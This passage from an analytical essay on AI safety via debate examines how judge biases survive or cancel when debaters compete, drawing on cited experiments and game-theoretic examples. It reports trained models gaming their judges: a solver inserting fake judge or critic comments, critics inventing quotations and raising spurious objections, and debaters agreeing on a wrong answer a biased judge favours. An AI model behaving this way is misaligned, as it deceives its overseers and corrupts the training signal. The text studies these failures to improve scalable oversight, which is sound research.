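|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| The student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
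| The opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

The wording lost most of its influence once the labels named the parties. But the choice between party labels now moved students by 45 points under one wording and 41 under the other, about as much as the wording had moved them with neutral labels. Each student still saw only one wording, so this did not test competing frames. It does show that a judge can become less sensitive to presentation without paying more attention to the merits. Druckman similarly notes that party labels may carry relevant information, but that people who rely on them may simply be replacing one weakness with another. The results are also evidence against the assumption that influences add, because the effect of the wording on the log-odds scale fell from about 1.9 with neutral labels to between 0.6 and 0.7 with party labels.

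Falling back on one's principles is a reasonable way to decide whether an extremist group should hold a rally. Many would call it the best outcome that fair competition could produce. On a factual question, the judge's starting view may just be wrong, and correcting it was the purpose of holding the debate. Take the judge who leaned toward answer A by 1 while the evidence favored B by 1. When A gained 0.8 from jargon and B gained 0.3, A won 62% of the time. If B learns to use jargon as well as A does, the total becomes

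*−1 + 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0*

and A's chance falls to 50%. On the evidence alone it would be 27%. The jargon has canceled out, and the rest of A's advantage comes from the judge's lean toward answer A, which B can't cancel by copying anything A does.

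## The case that a bias toward one answer survives competition

In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed the judge's starting beliefs among their reasons to worry about debate. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob knows it is false, but he may have no argument that would convince the judge.

The brevity of a debate adds to the difficulty. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, Bob's reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doubts. For example, Bob's claim that American policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft presupposes that such aircraft existed, and the judge thinks they never did. Alice knows they did, but she gains nothing by admitting it, so Bob must use some of his few statements to prove something that neither debater disputes.

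Irving and colleagues note that someone could expect debate to help people tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it would correct anyone's mistaken moral sentiment. They link this worry to a well-studied weakness in human reasoning.

### Belief bias

Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, regardless of whether it follows. In an example from *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), many people who are told that all flowers have petals and that all roses have petals accept that all roses must be flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow roses to be something else with petals.

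In 1983, Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. Some conclusions were believable, such as that some addictive things are not cigarettes, and others were hard to believe, such as that some cigarettes are not addictive. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows | 92% | 46% |
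| The conclusion does not follow | 92% | 8% |

Bob is like someone with a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion. People in the experiment accepted such arguments 46% of the time, and they accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions twice as often. However, Bob could point out the flaws in Alice's argument, which nobody did for the invalid arguments in the experiment.

In a reanalysis of 22 studies with 993 participants, Trippas and colleagues found that, overall, people could tell valid arguments from invalid ones about equally well whether or not they found the conclusion believable. Belief mainly changed how ready they were to call any argument valid, although its effect also varied with reasoning ability. This counts against the suggestion in the left column that people stop reasoning once they like a conclusion. It supports treating answer bias as a fixed amount added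 to the evidence, as the formula for the verdict does. It also helps Bob somewhat, because a judge who believes Alice can still recognize a better argument.

The studies used beliefs that mattered little to the participants, such as whether roses are flowers. People may be more stubborn about beliefs they care about. Trippas and colleagues cite an experiment by Batson in which evidence against people's stated religious beliefs sometimes made those beliefs more intense. If a judge reacted the same way, Bob's best argument could strengthen the bias.

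Language models also show belief bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 12 of 14 models were more accurate when logic and intuition agreed than when they conflicted. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 35.2% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, but only from 100% to 98.6% for Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters lost 31.6 points and an OpenAI model with 20 billion lost 0.8. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Since debate relies on a judge weaker than the debaters, developers can't assume that the judge will have the low bias of the strongest models.

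### Power and incentive

Bob may leave a false belief uncorrected because he can't change the judge's mind or because he has no reason to try. These two causes arise under different conditions, though they are easy to confuse.

Suppose that B is the right answer, that the evidence favors B by 1.0, and that the judge leans toward A by 2.0. Alice defends A and Bob defends B. The log-odds that the judge picks A are

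*−1.0 + 2.0 = 1.0*

and Alice wins 73% of the time.

If the organizers assigned these sides, Bob has a strong incentive to attack the judge's belief. Suppose he finds an argument that removes 1.5 of the bias. The total becomes

*−1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5*

and Bob wins 62% of the time instead of 27%. Even if the argument takes up words he could have used for evidence worth 0.2, he wins 57%. Under assigned sides, an answer bias is a one-sided bias, since only Alice can exploit it. Bob can attack it without hurting his own case, whereas a warning about a shared trick may cost him as much as it costs her.

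Alice will try to protect the belief. If she restores 1.0 of the 1.5 that Bob removed, the total is 0.5 and she wins 62% of the time. Irving and colleagues expect strong debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias, which helps if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and does harm otherwise. In this example, Bob is more likely to win only if he removes more than 1.0 after subtracting what Alice restores.

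With assigned sides, the doubt is about whether Bob can counter the judge's bias. Psychological research gives some reason to think that this depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues cite studies in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted people's belief bias. Studies had mixed results on whether time pressure matters. In debates, Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that human judges corrected some of their mistaken beliefs but weaker AI judges did not.

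Mathematical work on debate largely assumes that debaters can correct the judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The proof covers questions that a debater can break into smaller claims without making the answer too sensitive to errors in a few of them. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, either shows that her division is too sensitive or disputes one of the smaller claims. They continue until a person judges a small claim directly.

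For example, Alice's claim may be true only if most of the papers on a topic are sound and support it. She lists two-thirds of them as doing so, when at most half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be false entries on her list, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one if he picks from the list at random. Repeating this makes it very likely that he will catch her.

But Li and colleagues treat the person's judgment of the final small claim as correct. If a false belief leads the person to read every paper in Alice's favor, Bob can pick a false entry each time and still lose. Repetition doesn't help him, because the same belief decides every round.

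### When debaters choose their answers

When debaters can choose their answers, Bob doesn't have to defend B, so he and Alice each pick the answer more likely to win. The table shows Alice's chance of winning for each pair of answers, assuming that equally skilled debaters who give the same answer each win half the time.

| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | No argument reduces the bias | Argument removes 1.5 of the bias |
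|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% |
| A | B | 73% | 38% |
| B | A | 27% | 62% |
| B | B | 50% | 50% |

If no argument reduces the bias, Alice and Bob each do better by answering A, whatever the other answers. Both therefore answer A, and neither defends B. Neither gains by telling the judge that A is false, because both their rewards depend on it. If a debater's arguments can reduce the bias by 1.5, each does better by answering B, whatever the other answers, so both give B, the correct answer.

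The claim that no debater benefits from correcting an answer bias therefore holds only if debaters are free to choose their answers and argument can't reduce the bias below the weight of the evidence, which is 1.0 here. If sides are assigned, Bob benefits from any correction that is worth more than the words it takes. If debaters choose their answers but the bias is weaker or easier to correct, a debater benefits from answering B and correcting the judge.

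Free choice is more sensitive to this threshold than assigned sides are. Suppose Bob could remove 0.8 of the bias. With assigned sides, the total is

*−1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2*

and the judge picks the right answer 45% of the time, compared with 27% without the correction. With free choice, B still loses more often than it wins, so both debaters answer A. The right answer is never put forward, and the judge doesn't get even the partial correction. On the other side of the threshold, free choice does better. If Bob can remove 1.5, the judge picks B 62% of the time under assigned sides, but under free choice both debaters give B from the start. This gives a definite form to the suggestion in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate amplifies good judgment above some threshold and bad judgment below it.

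Training may also stop at the wrong answer when a better strategy exists. Early on, debaters may be able to remove only 0.5 of the bias. A debater who answers B against A then wins 38% of the time, so training teaches both to answer A. Once they always do, they get no practice at arguing for B and may never discover the argument that removes 1.5. It isn't an equilibrium for both to answer A here, since a debater who switched to B and argued well would win 62% of the time. But training that changes behavior in small steps has to pass through a period in which answering B usually loses.

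The debaters must also know or learn what the judge believes. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, models tended to choose positions that suited the judge's stated character over those that matched the models' own prior beliefs.

### How a debate that never happens can decide the answer

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models debaters who know the truth and a person who doesn't. The debaters choose their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the person has to accept their answer and there is no debate. If they disagree, each presents one piece of evidence per round, and the person adds up the evidence without accounting for how the debaters selected it.

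On the log-odds scale, a piece of evidence for a false answer is worth 1, and a piece of evidence for the true answer is worth a little more or less, depending on how easy the truth is to support. Suppose two debaters argue for two possible answers, evidence for the truth is worth 1.1, and the judge starts out 90% confident in the false answer, which is log-odds of about 2.2. Each round reduces this by only 0.1, because the opponent's evidence offsets most of the evidence for the truth. The judge still favors the false answer after 21 rounds and narrowly favors the true one after 22.

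If the rules allow 21 rounds or fewer, both debaters therefore do best to give the false answer. If the rules allow 22 or more, both do best to give the true answer, even if they would slightly prefer the person to be wrong. In each case they agree, so the person hears no evidence. Which answer they give depends on who would have won the debate if they had disagreed.

A long debate helps only when the truth is easier to support. If evidence for the truth is worth 0.9, each round favors the false answer by 0.1. With enough rounds, two debaters will both give the false answer, even if the person first favored the truth and the debaters slightly prefer the person to be right. Sornwanee also finds that a third debater can reverse the outcome, because an answer with more defenders receives more evidence.

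In the model, the person is unusually easy to persuade because every piece of evidence counts in full and the debaters never run out of it. A person who discounts repeated or selected evidence might never give up the initial belief, no matter how many rounds the debate lasts.

### The most persuasive answer

Kovařík and Carey describe the choice of answers in general terms. Once both debaters have answered, Alice can expect a certain reward if both argue as well as possible. Choosing answers is then a game played on a table of these rewards, with one entry for each pair of answers. If the rules treat the debaters alike and decide the speaking order at random, exchanging their answers exchanges their rewards:

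*Alice's reward for x against y = −(Alice's reward for y against x)*

Game theorists call this a symmetric zero-sum game. An answer scores 0 against itself, and two debaters who play optimally each have an expected score of 0. Each looks for an answer that no other answer beats. Kovařík and Carey therefore propose judging the design of a debate by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. The game's symmetry doesn't guarantee that this answer is true.

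Their scoring rule rewards a debater for being closer than the opponent to the judge's final belief. Debaters who agree are equally far from that belief, so both score 0 whatever the judge concludes, and neither has a reason to correct the judge.

In the version where debaters reveal facts, which Kovařík and Carey call features, the best answer depends on the judge's final belief, which may vary with who speaks first. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those in the range between the two possible final beliefs. They suggest modeling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong expectations about the world, and leave the analysis to future work.

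The following example is an illustration of that idea. A world has ten features, each either 0 or 1, and the question asks for their average. Five features are 1, so the true answer is 0.5. The judge wrongly expects each unseen feature to be worth 0.9 on average, and so starts with an estimate of 0.9. Each debater may reveal two features. A debater who wants a high estimate reveals two 1s, and a debater who wants a low one reveals two 0s. Six features remain unseen, so the judge's estimate is

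*(2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 6 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.74*

The order of speaking makes no difference, so the single best answer is 0.74, and both debaters give it. If Bob gave the true answer, 0.5, the debate would still end at 0.74. Alice's answer would match the judge's belief exactly and Bob's would be 0.24 away, so Bob would receive −0.24.

Each of Bob's facts is much stronger than each of Alice's. A 0 surprises the judge and lowers the estimate by 0.09, while a 1 raises it by only 0.01. Bob loses because he can't reveal enough 0s. The table shows what happens as the limit rises.

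| Features each debater reveals | Judge's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 |

When each debater reveals five features, the judge has seen all ten and has nothing left to guess, so the wrong expectation no longer matters. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that if one debater alone has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature, that debater can bring the judge to the truth without the opponent's help.

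More facts don't always correct a bias this way. Kovařík and Carey also consider facts that count as independent pieces of evidence for or against an answer. The judge's final log-odds are then the starting log-odds plus the weight of each fact. If the starting value is 2.0 too high, the final value is also 2.0 too high, however many facts the debaters present. Strong evidence can outweigh this error but can't remove it. When the evidence totals −1.0, a judge who leans toward A by 2.0 picks A 73% of the time, as before. When it totals −5.0, the judge picks A 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the bias.

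How much a debater can correct a judge's false belief therefore depends on what the belief is about. If it concerns particular facts that the debater can show the judge, each fact removes part of the error. If it is a general lean toward one answer, the debater needs enough evidence to outweigh it, and there may not be enough on a close question.

### Swapping sides

Holding a debate twice can make it fairer. Irving and colleagues suggest having Alice speak first in one debate and Bob in the other, so that neither benefits overall from the speaking order. The debaters could also swap answers. In the example with a bias of 2.0, whichever debater defends A would win 73% of the time and whichever defends B would win 27%, so Alice and Bob would each win half the time on average.

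The judge would still pick A 73% of the time. Exchanging places corrects for an order bias because each answer gets a turn in the favored position. An answer bias follows the answer, so if the debaters exchange answers, each benefits equally, but the judge still favors the wrong answer. Training copies of one system against each other has the same limitation. Equal win rates show that the debaters are well matched, but the rates would also be equal if both had learned to give the wrong answer the judge favors.

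According to Kovařík and Carey, if reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards a great deal, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. But when the judge is biased, a debate can reach the wrong answer without this warning sign. In the ten-feature example, the order has no effect, yet with two features per debater the answer is wrong by 0.24.

### Where lies succeeded in the digit experiment

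The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gives early evidence about the errors that remain after competition. Irving and colleagues compared the mistakes of the judge, an image classifier, with and without debate. Without debate, the judge saw random pixels, and its mistakes were spread somewhat randomly over the digits. In the debates, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

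The experiment assigned one debater to lie but did not fix which wrong digit it had to defend. For each image, the researchers ran a debate for each of the nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. The result therefore depended on whichever wrong digit was easiest to convince the judge of.

Errors that cluster are more dangerous than the same number of random ones, because debaters can learn to seek them out. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that human judges may be wrong on only a small share of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer most debates toward those questions. A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy in debates. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that when AI agents do safety research, optimization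 will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The digit classifier isn't a close model of a person with a false belief. Its mistakes on random pixels show no strong preference for 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think the clusters probably came from a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. The strokes of a 5 fall roughly where an 8 also has strokes, so showing more of the 5 does little to rule out an 8. The honest debater could see the whole image and was rewarded for correcting the judge. But the rules kept it from proving that the digit was not an 8, which required revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

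## Whether both debaters can use the same trick equally well

In the digit experiment, the debaters could only reveal pixels, so rhetoric played no part. Debaters who use language can also try to impress the judge. A style bias then cancels out only if both debaters can use the same tricks, benefit equally from them and face the same drawbacks, and if the tricks don't change how much weight the judge gives the evidence. No experiment has tested all four conditions together, but several provide evidence about one or two of them.

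### A trick on one side only

Liu and colleagues published the most direct measurement with human judges in October 2026. They used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accuses the real culprit, and the other accuses an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had thought them guilty. Each side speaks three times, first to describe the scene, then to make its accusation and finally to rebut the other side.

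Four of the debates, one per story, contain no deliberate trick. In the other 64, one side uses verbosity, jargon, anchoring or fallacies. A side using anchoring keeps returning to the facts it presented first and arranges its later reasoning around them. A side using fallacies repeatedly relies on a faulty form of argument, such as a false choice between two options.

The tricks supported the true accusation as often as the false one, so their effect on verdicts can be measured separately from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 judges read one debate, named the culprit and earned a small bonus if correct. On average, verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the side with the trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

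| Trick | Judges | Shift toward the side that used it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own, and their effects did not differ detectably from one another. The data therefore support the claim that tricks of this kind sway people, but not the claim that any particular one does, such as jargon or length.

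Few judges noticed the tricks. When asked after the verdict, 55% of those who had read a debate with a trick reported some bias, but so did 49% of those whose debate had none. Only 30% named the side that used the trick, and 11% also named the kind of trick. Judges who said they were familiar with a trick were just as likely to side with the debater who used it as judges who weren't. So if the opponent doesn't point out a trick, most judges won't notice it on their own.

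Judges who correctly named the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. They were all asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. The difference therefore may not show that a warning would help.

The raw percentages also contain a hint that the two sides did not gain equally. Side A always spoke first.

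| Who used a trick | Judges | Judges who chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B | 149 | 49.7% |

Side A gained nothing from its tricks, while side B's tricks lowered side A's win rate by 21 percentage points. Liu and colleagues fitted an equation that gives both sides the same gain, so it averages out this difference. On the log-odds scale, A's gain was about −0.2 and B's was about 0.9. If those were the true gains and they simply added up, the tricks would be far from cancelling out, and A would win 45% of debates in which both sides used a trick, compared with 71% when neither did.

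The hint is weak because only 72 people judged a debate without tricks. The difference between the two gains is just short of statistical significance (p is about 0.06, based on a rough calculation from the percentages). It would be worth checking whether a trick works better for the later speaker or for the side that is behind.

### The comparison that is missing

Liu and colleagues left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the plain version of the argument instead of the altered version the judge read. A live opponent could have copied the trick, flagged it, or at least replied to the altered version. The 8.6 points measure the trick's advantage against an opponent who doesn't respond to it, and proponents of debate have never claimed that this advantage would be zero. The paper's title, which calls debate "compromised", claims more than the experiment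 can support.

Liu and colleagues also selected for debates in which the trick worked. Six language models judged each debate with and without the trick. The researchers kept the altered version only if at least one model moved toward the side with the trick and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new one. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how much an average attempt at rhetoric gains. It is a better guide to what trained debaters would gain, because training also keeps tricks that work.

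Most importantly, in no debate did both sides use a trick. A full test of whether the two sides' tricks cancel out needs four versions of each debate: one where neither side uses the trick, one where only A does, one where only B does, and one where both do. Each version has to run twice, once with fixed speeches and once with opponents who can reply. The table gives A's chance of winning in each of these eight groups if all four conditions hold. It uses the earlier figures: the evidence favors B by 1.0, the trick is worth 1.0 to either side, and a specific warning removes 60% of the opponent's gain but takes up words worth 0.2.

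| Who uses the trick | Opponents can't reply | Opponents can flag the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27% | 27% |
| Only A | 50% | 40% |
| Only B | 12% | 17% |
| Both | 27% | 27% |

If the tricks cancel out, the first and last rows match. If the rows differ, the direction of the difference helps show why, as long as each speaker has the better case in half of the debates. If one speaker gains more from the trick, verdicts would move toward that speaker whichever side was right. If the trick obscures the evidence, verdicts would move toward 50% in both halves of the debates.

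Such an experiment would need about 770 verdicts in each group, or more than 6,000 in all, to estimate the difference between two rows to within five percentage points. Researchers could reduce the cost by asking each person to judge several debates, or by starting with AI judges.

### Equal roles in training

Training is a different kind of test, because debaters who learn from a judge's verdicts should discover whichever tricks work on that judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had retrained on human verdicts.

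The researchers' rules came close to the conditions under which the judge's biases would cancel out. Both debaters wrote at the same time, each defended an assigned answer, and the judge saw their speeches in random order. During training, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, and the number of words the debaters quoted from the story rose by 96%. When the researchers trained the same model as a lone consultant, it learned to repeat itself and the judge became no more accurate.

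Arnesen and colleagues point out that a trick such as repetition shouldn't improve accuracy if it works equally well for true and false answers. Something else must have produced the 4-point gain, and the extra quotations are the obvious candidate. The cancellation argument predicts this, because once both debaters have the same tricks, they can only get ahead with better evidence. However, the experiment didn't measure style, so it can't confirm that the tricks canceled out.

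The debaters' success also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. Across stages of training, the correlation between their win rates with the two judges was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters had therefore learned little that worked on only one judge, although they may have learned to exploit a bias that both judges share.

Exposing the opponent's errors seems to have mattered little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. It was as accurate in debates with only one speech per side, which left no room for rebuttal, as in debates with two.

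Another of their comparisons comes close to showing that a bias both sides can use cancels out. With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. The researchers then had the judge score a consultant for each answer separately and picked the answer with the higher score, which raised accuracy to 72%. If a judge tends to believe whoever is speaking, both scores rise and the effect cancels when they are compared. But the second consultant also brought evidence for the other answer, which may account for some or all of the improvement.

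### A solver and a critic

In experiments published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model much stronger than the judge both to solve competition mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. The judge stayed the same throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the solver soon surpassed it.

The researchers compared this debate with two other ways of training the solver. In one, the same judge read the solution without criticism. In the other, the solver's reward depended on the true answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

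| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The first two rows differ by only about 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics make this difference look more certain than it is, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

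The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. The researchers measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one who does no better than chance. Without a critic, this correlation fell steadily, and the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without an answer key, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so the 2-point difference understates the value of a method that keeps accuracy near its peak.

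Without a critic, the solver learned a crude trick of adding comments to its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge, or a critic who had found no errors. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, so a general warning was not enough to prevent this. The solver did not develop the habit when it trained against a real critic.

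Kenton and colleagues don't know why the critic had this effect. It may have exposed tricks, or it may have directed the judge's attention to the mathematics. The effect is unlikely to come from both sides using the same trick equally, because the critic has no obvious equivalent to the solver's impersonation. The results show that an opponent can protect a judge, but not that style biases cancel out.

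### How a preference for length became a preference for "incorrect"

The protection depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew much longer, and it was soon winning on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues then held the critic to between 50 and 150 words, which prevented this but left it less room to explain subtle errors. Results were similar across the limits they tried, although a critic with 150 words was more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

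The solver and critic were the same model, so neither was more skilled at writing long arguments. They differed in their jobs. The solver had to find an answer, while the critic read the solution before writing, could object to any step, and had the last word. So training copies of one model against each other doesn't ensure that both can use a trick equally well.

The debaters' unequal jobs also changed the effect of the judge's bias. Most of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward rose whenever the judge rejected a solution, right or wrong, so it later rarely conceded anything. When one debater almost always argues "incorrect", a judge's bias toward longer speeches becomes a bias toward the answer "incorrect".

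To see how this affects the solver's reward in the formula, suppose the evidence favors the truth by 1.0 and the critic gains more from style than the solver does.

| Critic's lead from style | Judge accepts a right solution | Judge accepts a wrong solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

The last column shows how much better the solver does with a correct solution than with an incorrect one. When the critic wins almost every time, the solver nearly always loses with either kind, so it learns little mathematics from the verdicts. In this model, however, the difference never reaches zero, so a solver might still improve under a judge who rejects nearly everything.

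That may help to explain why the solver's accuracy rose in a second experiment from 2026, even though the critic there also exploited the judge, with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues, who discuss this experiment because its design resembles theirs, emphasize another difference. The problems were easier, and the solver could already do most of them, which they think is why the researchers restricted the length of its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore have been easy to obtain. Both experiments showed that a critic rewarded for every rejection learns to mislead the judge unless something restrains it.

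### When the solver can answer back

Letting the solver reply gives it a chance to use the critic's tricks. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a weaker judge, which could not reason privately before its verdict and had to explain itself in fewer than fifty words. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold type and capitals. When the solver could reply, it also used bold type and capitals, and accused the critic of misconduct.

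The judge was more reliable and the solver more accurate with this third turn than without it. This is the closest any experiment discussed here comes to having both sides use the same trick, and the result is what we would expect if the trick's effects cancel out. But the result could also be explained by the solver's chance to deny the invented quotations, which restores evidence instead of balancing style, or by the solver speaking last instead of the critic. The extra turn made no difference with the stronger judge, because that judge had stayed reliable without it.

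In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied similar exchanges without training any models. It generated many solutions and criticisms for each problem and selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made them win more often even though fewer were correct. Adding a critic prevented this. Giving the solver extra reasoning instead of a critic did not prevent it, so the critic's benefit on these problems didn't come only from adding more text.

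Choosing the most persuasive criticism instead of a random one made no clear difference to the solver's accuracy. This suggests that the critic doesn't need to be as well adapted to the judge as the solver is. Early experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than having no critic.

The difference in method may explain the disagreement. Selection can only choose among texts that a model already writes, whereas training can teach the model a new trick to use on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that a solver trained on fewer problems was worse at solving new ones, but its ability to persuade the judge on them fell much less. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic might cope with the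 best of twenty solutions and still fail against a solver trained for thousands of steps to persuade the judge. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

Replying did not always help in its tests. On problems that required formal proofs, letting the solver answer the critic made the solver win more often but lowered its accuracy. Having the last word may have given the solver an advantage that depended little on whether it was right.

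### Two solutions and no critic

Judge biases should cancel most easily when both sides have the same role. Kenton and colleagues tried this by showing the judge two solutions to the same problem, both from the model in training and neither with a critic, and rewarding whichever one the judge preferred. They hoped that a wrong solution would be less likely to pass when shown beside a correct one.

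The model could use any trick it knew in either solution, and it did not have to defend an assigned answer in either one. Yet it learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw both solutions together than when the judge read one at a time. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge preferring solutions for reasons other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, and they did not analyze which tricks the model learned.

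Equal access can fail in this way because it makes the debaters' style equal only on average. In the earlier example, uneven gains lowered the judge's accuracy by only a few points, but they can do more harm to what the model learns.

Suppose the judge gives a solution 1.0 for being right and 1.0 for sounding more confident than the other, and one of the two solutions happens to sound more confident. If both are right or both are wrong, the more confident one wins 73% of the time. A right solution has the same advantage over a wrong one when both sound equally confident. If sounding confident is easier to learn than mathematics, the model learns it first. The judge's bias stops deciding verdicts only once every solution sounds equally confident, and by then the model may have learned less mathematics than it would have without the bias. This experiment concerns what the debaters learn before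 they reach the point that the cancellation argument describes.

### The place in the order and the part in the debate

Some advantages, such as speaking first, can't be copied by the other debater. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, people identified the culprit 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. In the debates without tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that speaking first helped more than any of the tricks.

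The design can't establish this, however. The side that accused the real culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders means comparing different stories. Among the people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest. If the culprit was more obvious in the two stories where the true accusation came first, the same gap would appear without any order bias. Liu and colleagues consider their design balanced, but four stories are too few to even out such differences. Showing the same debates to other people in the opposite order would separate the effect of order from the effect of the story.

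The direction also differs from that in earlier experiments by Carro and colleagues (2025), where an AI judge favored the second speaker. People and AI models may differ in which speaker they favor, or the advantage may depend on whether the second speaker has a real chance to respond.

A judge may also favor one role, such as the opposition. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 debates on six policy proposals among ten language models. Each model argued for a proposal about as often as against one. A jury of six AI judges, two copies each of three models, gave the win to the opposition in 71.7% of the debates, an advantage of about 0.9 in log-odds.

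Greater skill can't explain the result, since the same models argued both sides. Speaking last can't explain it either, because both sides wrote each round's speeches at the same time. The researchers also worded the proposals so that each side had something definite to prove. But policy questions have no answer key, and the opposition may have had the better case on most of the six proposals. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates. Prasad and Nguyen don't explain the imbalance, and they don't rely on the jury for their main findings, which concern the debaters' overconfidence.

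If the jury favored the opposition, the bias would resemble the one that helped the critic in the mathematics experiment. The opposition always argues "no", so a preference for that role is also a preference for that answer. Like any answer bias, it would remain if the two models swapped roles. To distinguish a preference for the role from a preference for the policy, researchers could reword a proposal to ban something as a proposal to keep it legal. The arguments against the ban would then support the proposal. If they still won, the judges would either favor keeping it legal or find the arguments for doing so better, and if they lost, the judges would favor whoever opposes the proposal.

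### Accuracy lost even when tricks cancel

Even if none of these inequalities arises, style can obscure the evidence, as in the earlier example of dense jargon on both sides. With the two gains from style canceled out, the chance of a correct verdict is

*1 / (1 + e^(−weight × evidence))*

Here the evidence favors the right answer, and a weight of 1 gives the evidence its full effect. The table shows the loss when jargon halves the weight. The earlier example is the row for evidence of 1.0.

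| Evidence for the right answer | Accuracy at full weight | Accuracy at half weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 6 points |
| 1.0 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 2.0 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 3.0 | 95% | 82% | 13 points |

Judge accuracy drops little on close questions because it was already near 50%. It drops most on questions where the evidence is fairly clear and a judge who could follow it would usually be right.

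Halving the weight given to evidence also roughly halves the reward for being right during training. When evidence of 1.0 gets full weight, a debater with the right answer wins 46 percentage points more often than one with the wrong answer. At half weight, the difference is 24 points.

Some evidence suggests that rhetoric can reduce a judge's attention to substance. As the solver without a critic learned to exploit its judge, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates with a critic, the judge kept checking the solution step by step. That is encouraging, but the critic had a word limit, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when both sides use as much rhetoric as they like.

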